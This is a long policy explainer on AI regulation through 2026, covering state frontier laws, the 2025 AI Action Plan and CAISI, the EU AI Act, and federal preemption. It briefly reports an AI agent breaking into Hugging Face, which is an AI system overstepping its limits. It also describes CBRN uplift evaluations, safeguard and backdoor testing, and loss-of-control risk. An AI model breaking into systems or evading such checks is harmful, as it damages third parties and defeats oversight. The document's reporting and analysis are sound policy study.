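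| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | No, after amendment | No |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; sooner if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

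For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under the laws that followed it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2 percent of it to the newer penalty, so these laws depend heavily on companies' wish to avoid the publicity of a finding against them.

The earlier opponents divided over these laws. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. OpenAI welcomed the law once Newsom signed it, despite its lobbying that summer, and so did Meta. Collin McCune of a16z acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of start-ups, but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI and let a state lead on a national question. Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

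In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended RAISE Act while asking for a federal law. A political group partly financed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made the act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, its first target in a congressional race. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic also backed SB 315, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work.

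OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2024, when Kwon wanted frontier rules to come from Washington rather than a "patchwork of state laws". One possible reason is that the states had begun to copy one another. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the American AI market at roughly 40 percent, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the laws now amount to a national standard in practice. Similar state laws weaken the patchwork objection, but they don't explain why OpenAI accepted yearly audits, which neither California nor New York requires. a16z still objected to state rules on model development, and its remaining hope was that Congress or the president would override them.

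## The 2025 AI Action Plan: deregulation with weapons testing

While state legislators were turning SB 1047 into milder laws, the Trump administration kept the federal testing program it had inherited from Biden but renamed the institute that ran it and narrowed the list of risks. In July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan, which combined testing for weapons risks with a long list of deregulatory measures.

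### The Paris speech and the new name

Vice President JD Vance signaled the administration's approach at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He thought it would be won with power plants and chip factories. The United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

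Light-touch advocates saw their own principles in Vance's speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its "permissionless innovation-oriented vision" and its rejection of precautionary regulation. But Vance had also qualified his position, saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as quoted in Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

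On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the institute's 2024 strategy, described in NIST and ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), with CAISI's mission in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
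|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, because "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" | Help companies test and secure commercial AI |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Other countries | Work with their safety institutes | Examine rival countries' models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules |

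The old institute's guidelines and testing agreements were voluntary, so it had no power to limit anyone. Lutnick nevertheless said that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. Both were partly right, because the institute kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks but dropped public safety and individual rights from its mission.

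### The deregulatory measures

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Dean Ball, a policy writer then working at the White House, helped draft it, and David Sacks was one of three officials who signed the introduction. The plan quotes Vance's claim in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a version of the regulatory capture charge in which regulation entrenches established companies. Its first chapter calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

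Under the plan, the White House science office would ask businesses which federal rules were holding AI back, and the budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission would review investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's AI rules before funding projects there. NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to AI risks.

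Most of these measures directed officials to look for obstacles. After Biden's order was revoked, the federal government had few binding rules specifically for AI developers, so there was little to repeal. The pressure on states was potentially more important because several were writing such rules.

On open models, the White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". That rules out licensing. It also limits what government testing can do, because officials who find a dangerous ability can warn the developer but cannot stop the release.

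### Testing frontier models

Near its end, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025) states that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ...", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers and with help from agencies with expertise in these weapons. It was also to check foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behavior.

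The White House justified the tests by arguing that because American models lead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. In 2023 Marc Andreessen had used competition with China as a reason to build AI as fast as possible, and the AI Action Plan used foreign competition as a reason to also test American models. Even someone who trusts American companies completely could accept this argument.

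Biden's order had listed models that escape human control through deception as a third danger, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The plan's testing passage omits this danger, but elsewhere in the plan the White House admits that the workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a research program on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output) and control. Its stated reason is that the military can't rely on systems whose behavior it can't predict, which is a narrower concern than losing control of them.

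This testing needs specialists whom AI companies pay very well. The plan told agencies, including CAISI, to "prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers", and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers. By September 30, 2026, a NIST staff page (2026) listed the team that assesses frontier models as "not hiring at this time". The team may have filled its posts or run out of money for new ones. The plan set no hiring target and could not appropriate funds.

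### Screening DNA orders

The plan's strictest safety measure concerns the screening of custom DNA orders and does not apply to AI developers. Scientists can buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone who had learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen might still need to buy the genetic material, so screening can stop an attack that the model's safeguards failed to prevent.

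The Biden administration issued a screening framework in 2024. Before the plan came out, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised the White House to preserve that framework and to have the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent" develop biosecurity tests for models. The plan went further on screening in one respect. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says that every institution receiving federal research money would have to use suppliers with robust screening, and that the government would enforce this instead of trusting voluntary statements. Suppliers would also share data on suspicious customers, which could expose a buyer who splits one order among several companies.

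This is a binding ex ante rule. Light-touch advocates could accept it fairly easily because it controls a physical material, and Adam Thierer had seen some merit in such controls in 2023. But a private buyer without federal funding could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Implementation was also slow. In May 2025 Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

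### How a CBRN evaluation works

Evaluations for weapons risks try to measure marginal risk, usually as "uplift", which is how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a large study of this kind by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights.

They defined the attacker as a novice, which in most fields meant someone who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The attack had to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Participants then received a fictional attacker's life story and motives, and wrote a plan on paper.

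The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One used only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. The third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Comparing the groups shows how much the model helps people who start from nothing, and comparing the third group's two drafts shows how much it improves an existing plan.

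Experts graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the difference between the groups' averages was statistically significant and large enough to matter, by criteria they recommend setting in advance. The company then used the result to decide on safeguards and release.

Participants with the model sometimes wrote plans whose instructions the experts rated as highly as an expert's own. But the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Even expert-level answers add little if a determined reader could have found equally good ones elsewhere. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which was judging its own technology, but the blind grading makes the result more credible than a company's assurance alone.

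A good plan may also fail in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave half of them leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without:

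(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The chatbot group did slightly worse, but with so few successes the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The chatbot group got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

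Even a much larger trial would leave out most of what a government wants to know. The expected harm from misuse is roughly:

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An uplift study estimates the change in the second term for one type of attacker. It can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, and a capable chatbot might encourage more people to try. Gupta and colleagues deliberately studied people with little training, so their result may not hold for a skilled chemist. Researchers also can't test a plan for a mass-casualty attack by carrying it out. A reassuring result soon goes out of date, because the next model may be better and users learn to ask better questions. The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

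### What CAISI published

One of CAISI's public evaluations, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), examined a Chinese model that anyone can download. In one cybersecurity test, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs web code in Chrome and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Across 41 such flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4 percent of the possible steps, compared with 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. To measure the most the American models could do, CAISI used versions without their outer layer of safeguards for this test.

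CAISI then tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten attack-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it could not show whether a novice could have made a weapon with the model's help.

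The assessment also gives some idea of how long a "preview" lasts. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and in cyberattacks as one from February 2026. A dangerous ability that officials found in an American model might therefore appear in a freely available Chinese one four to six months later. That is probably enough time to fix some software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

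Most of the model evaluations that NIST lists for CAISI since mid-2025 concern Chinese models. CAISI's work on American models is harder to see, partly because companies share unreleased products with it in confidence. NIST (2026) reports that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that agreements announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified settings. OpenAI disclosed some results itself. According to CyberScoop, the American and British institutes studied ChatGPT's cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and the work with NIST found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product when the developer wants to cooperate. At the end of 2026, CAISI was still seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

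### Why both sides liked the plan

The plan had more than 90 policy goals by R Street Institute's count, and almost everyone could find something in it to praise. Andreessen Horowitz had good reason to be pleased, since Ramaswamy and colleagues had asked the White House in March 2025 to support open-source models and to give start-ups access to computing power, data and evaluation tools. In the introduction to the firm's August podcast on the plan, Casado and colleagues celebrated a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and credited the plan with putting science and open source at the center. They did not single out the weapons tests there for praise or criticism.

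People who worried about catastrophic risk singled out other parts of the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the national-security evaluations first but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation found six areas in which the plan increased oversight and reduced risk, and considered the research on interpretability and control central to it. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the proposals for responding to AI incidents and securing military systems.

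Neither side gave up much in this agreement. The plan placed no new duty on AI developers, so light-touch advocates had nothing to oppose. Safety groups had feared that the administration would abolish federal testing, and a voluntary program was better than none.

### A new view of risk or a new label

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) writes that the administration moved the federal focus from AI safety to AI security. The two overlap, since a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon is a problem for both. For chemical, biological and cyber risks, the shift mostly changed the label, because the old institute had already been testing for them.

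"Safety" had included discrimination and other harms to individual rights, which the Trump administration associated with censorship and left-wing politics. Calling the work "security" let officials drop those subjects and keep the weapons tests without seeming to continue Biden's policy. The plan included money for research on loss of human control but left that risk off the list of tests. The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's mission makes that omission harder to correct, because nobody can demonstrate the risk without a test for it.

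There is little evidence that officials changed their minds about the danger between February and July. In Paris, Vance attacked excessive caution but did not deny that AI could help people make weapons. The AI Action Plan said that it might, and that the government should watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". These positions are compatible, and different officials may have held them all along. The administration did change its public position on policy tools, as it now endorsed government testing of frontier models, though only with the developers' consent.

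A second renaming changed only the label. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its mission stayed almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI", and its testing was still limited to "demonstrable risks".

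## Pressure to weaken or delay the EU rules for general-purpose AI

CAISI can test an American model only if the developer agrees, but the European Union's AI Act makes testing mandatory. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models, wherever they are based, have had to evaluate those models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. European governments, American officials and companies on both continents tried to remove, soften or postpone these duties.

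Opponents of regulation won long delays to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, rather than to its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Reports that Brussels "delayed the AI Act" mostly refer to the high-risk rules, which cover AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The GPAI rules apply to the model itself, before anyone has chosen a purpose for it. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications may fall under the high-risk rules, while the company that trained the underlying model falls under the GPAI rules.

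### What the Act requires of model developers

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. OpenAI told Axios that it publishes such summaries (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk".

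The Act defines systemic risk as a danger that arises from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

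Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the models and their hardware.

The argument that regulation entrenches large companies is stronger against the EU's AI Act than against SB 53. The Act has no revenue test like California's $500 million, and its training threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. That much computation would cost about $14 million at the 2024 chip prices used above for SB 1047. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model from the French start-up Mistral, took about twice as many operations as the threshold.

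The EU penalties are also much larger than those in the American state laws. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the EU maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had $164.5 billion in revenue in 2024, 3 percent would be about $4.9 billion.

### The resistance of 2023

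The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some to its version in June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and companies objected. Sam Altman had already said in May that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, eight days after he asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency for AI. He withdrew the threat within two days. At the end of June, Yann LeCun and more than 150 executives, including those of Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

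The most serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of general-purpose models. Developers would describe each model's abilities and limits under a code of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking it. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. Opponents of SB 1047 later summed up this principle as "regulate uses, not models".

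France and Germany had AI companies to protect. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, and Germany had hopes for Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg. A commercial motive doesn't make their argument wrong, but the argument deals with catastrophic misuse as poorly in Europe as it does in California.

On December 8 the negotiators agreed on modest duties for all models and heavier ones for those above the threshold. The three governments failed to keep the duties voluntary, but they got a role for codes of practice, which providers could follow to show compliance. Three days later President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. All the member states nevertheless endorsed the text in February 2024.

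### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 doesn't specify how a company should assess a systemic risk, or when it has done enough. The Code of Practice supplies those details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (July 10, 2025). The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers. The copyright chapter asks them, among other things, to take technical steps against infringing outputs and to give copyright holders a way to complain, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

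The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, chaired one of the groups that drafted it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that starts well before release. A company first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier will need. It also estimates when one of its models will reach a higher tier than any has so far. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

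While developing the model, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computation. Before release it must complete a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyze each one, using tests of the model and outside evidence such as past incidents and the abilities of competing models.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under the framework.
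4. If they are not, add safeguards and begin again.

Every company must examine four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also follows a set process to decide whether its model poses other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. The Trump administration, by contrast, left loss of control off the list of tests in its AI Action Plan.

After release, a company that learns of a serious incident must send its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

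The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, so none of this is licensing. But the preamble to the safety chapter would alarm defenders of permissionless innovation, because signatories "recognise the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where the science is incomplete. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the chapter, probably to make compliance easier. The sentence on precaution imposes no duty of its own.

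### Lobbying over the drafts

The experts published three drafts of the code of practice between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions a general survey and separate workshops where model providers could comment. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft's requirements unworkable and said Meta would not sign the code as it stood. Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, called the code a step in the wrong direction. In Paris the same month, JD Vance attacked European regulation.

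In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code. The final code came out on July 10, about ten weeks late. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) also notes the delay. American pressure may have contributed, as may the difficulty of satisfying a thousand participants.

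The drafters cut the code's safety and security commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly by merging some. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to an optional one. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this was dangerous. The assessments of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks remained in every draft.

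### The request for a pause, and who signed

On July 3, 2025, a week before the code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the general-purpose AI rules, due in August 2025, and the high-risk rules, due a year later. They complained mainly that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and asked for time to simplify them. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* described the refusal as a decision for the time being.

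Mistral agreed to sign the code within days of its publication. This was consistent with its request for a delay, because a company that had failed to postpone the law would still want the simplest way to comply. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, although Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on August 1. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the list. Google signed despite its earlier criticism, and Walker said he still worried that the rules would slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

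Meta refused to sign the code. Kaplan wrote on July 18, 2025 that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The drafters maintained that it created no new obligations. Kaplan's objection had some basis, since the two-week and five-day deadlines are not in Article 55. But the code is optional, and a company that dislikes the deadlines can show another way that it has managed its risks. Meta still has the same legal duties as other developers, but it gave up the easier way to meet them.

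Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Act and the code very harmful to innovation. The Commission notes that xAI must therefore prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

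Four months after refusing a pause, the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. This was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates to November 19, 2025. The proposal would have postponed the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

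The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. They reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
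|---|---|---|
| GPAI: documentation, copyright and training summaries | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| GPAI: systemic-risk duties | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| GPAI: models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| GPAI: Commission's power to fine | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, except that systems already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
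| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as education and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The original *Article 113, EU AI Act* shows that the one-year gap between the GPAI duties and the power to fine was already in the Act when it passed in 2024, so it was not a concession to the later campaigns. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the GPAI obligations.

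Lawmakers gave practical reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national authorities. There is good evidence that the authorities were late. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was the previous August.

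The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission must now publish its view of whether a code is adequate, and model developers may rely on an adequate code.

The second change made supervision stricter. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under the final text, officials can inspect such a company's European offices, copy its records and impose daily penalties to force it to cooperate. The Omnibus, though meant to simplify the rules, also banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

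### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from GPAI providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission had adopted procedural rules for these evaluations on July 20, including how models are accessed through their APIs.

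The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative before August. He took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

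The rules had already faced a test in July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, Gao reports. The code allows several days for a first report, so the complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a rule. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

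Staffing may limit what the Office can do with the answers. It has 145 employees, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. In an open letter described by Uuk, Stuart Russell and other signatories say that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check companies' claims about computation and test results.

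American pressure also continued. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Fining an American developer under the AI Act would probably bring a similar response, which gives officials a reason to hesitate even when the Act permits a fine.

### Which objections prevailed

Objections to cost had some success. The Omnibus extended several concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, and the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* presented the Omnibus as a step toward a more competitive Europe. But most of the savings apply to high-risk systems, and a company training a model above 10^25 operations gained little.

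The company heads argued in one letter that legal uncertainty justified delaying both the high-risk rules and the GPAI rules, but the argument succeeded only for the high-risk rules. The most likely reason is that the standards for high-risk systems were not ready when companies needed them, while the code for GPAI models was ready, though only three weeks ahead. Companies that had asked for clearer rules could hardly keep citing legal uncertainty as a reason for delay once they had signed the code.

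Politics may have mattered too, because the high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, whereas most of the leading models are American. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral is European and got no delay either.

The objection to the idea of systemic risk failed in December 2023 and had not regained support by the end of 2026. France, Germany and Italy had argued that the danger lay in how AI was used. In 2025 Meta complained instead about uncertainty and the code's scope, and xAI about copyright and innovation. Neither company justified its refusal by claiming that catastrophic risk was imaginary. They may have picked the complaints most likely to succeed in Brussels, so this is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind about the danger.

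## The drive to override state AI laws

American companies and investors who disliked the EU's rules could only lobby Brussels. They had a stronger option against state laws, because Congress can override them, and from 2025 the White House wanted it to. Supporters tried a statutory moratorium, then lawsuits and funding threats against states, then a proposed national standard. Congress had still not passed a preemption statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

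### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail when it conflicts with state law. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, a panel discussion released after the moratorium failed, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem describes three forms of preemption. In express preemption, Congress forbids a type of state law outright. In conflict preemption, a state law gives way because nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or because it undermines a federal policy. In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave the states no room to regulate it. Nuclear power plant safety is the usual example.

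Conflict and field preemption both depend on substantial federal rules, and the United States had very few for AI developers. Supporters of preemption therefore needed Congress to forbid state laws expressly. Congress may do that for most commercial subjects, though it can't order states to pass laws or order state officials to enforce federal ones.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, asked Kedem whether Congress would have to regulate transparency, for example, before it could displace state transparency laws. "Not necessarily," Kedem replied. He cited Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post. It blocks many state tort claims without being a tort law itself. So Congress could legally override state AI safety laws without replacing them.

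### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. If California forbids part of how the model is built, the developer will probably change the model for everyone, including Texans, who had no vote on the California law. a16z quotes Biden's Justice Department making this argument about pork. The department warned that state rules would force the pork industry to conform to whichever large state was "the greatest outlier".

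The other main argument is about cost. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that was especially hard on start-ups. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force in summer 2025 and nearly 1,000 more had been proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Trump also argued that state regulation was too risky in a race with China, Fortune (2026) reported.

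How much state AI laws differ and whom they cover matter more than how many there are. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was a strong example for the cost argument. It required businesses that used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to run risk programs and assess the effects every year. A small company selling to such businesses in many states could face several versions of those duties. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the act but later supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

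The cost argument is much weaker against the frontier safety laws that followed SB 1047. Those laws mostly exempt small companies, and they are similar enough that one published safety plan could probably satisfy all of them. The argument about outliers still applies, since a state that banned a model's release would in practice ban it nationally, but no state has enacted such a ban.

### The ten-year moratorium

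In 2024, Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period" without new AI rules. In May 2025, House Republicans put a version of it into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes. Every provision in a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee rewrote the ban in June as a condition on $500 million of new money for BEAD, the federal broadband program. A state could keep its laws by refusing the money.

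Microsoft, Meta and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors' letter against it. Nearly two-thirds of the 27 Republican governors at the time therefore opposed a measure that their own party's White House wanted.

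Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators objected mainly because their states already had AI laws they valued and because the measure put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about losing state laws that protected children online and consumers' privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some of these laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium.

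The Senate adopted the amendment to strike the moratorium 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* (2025).

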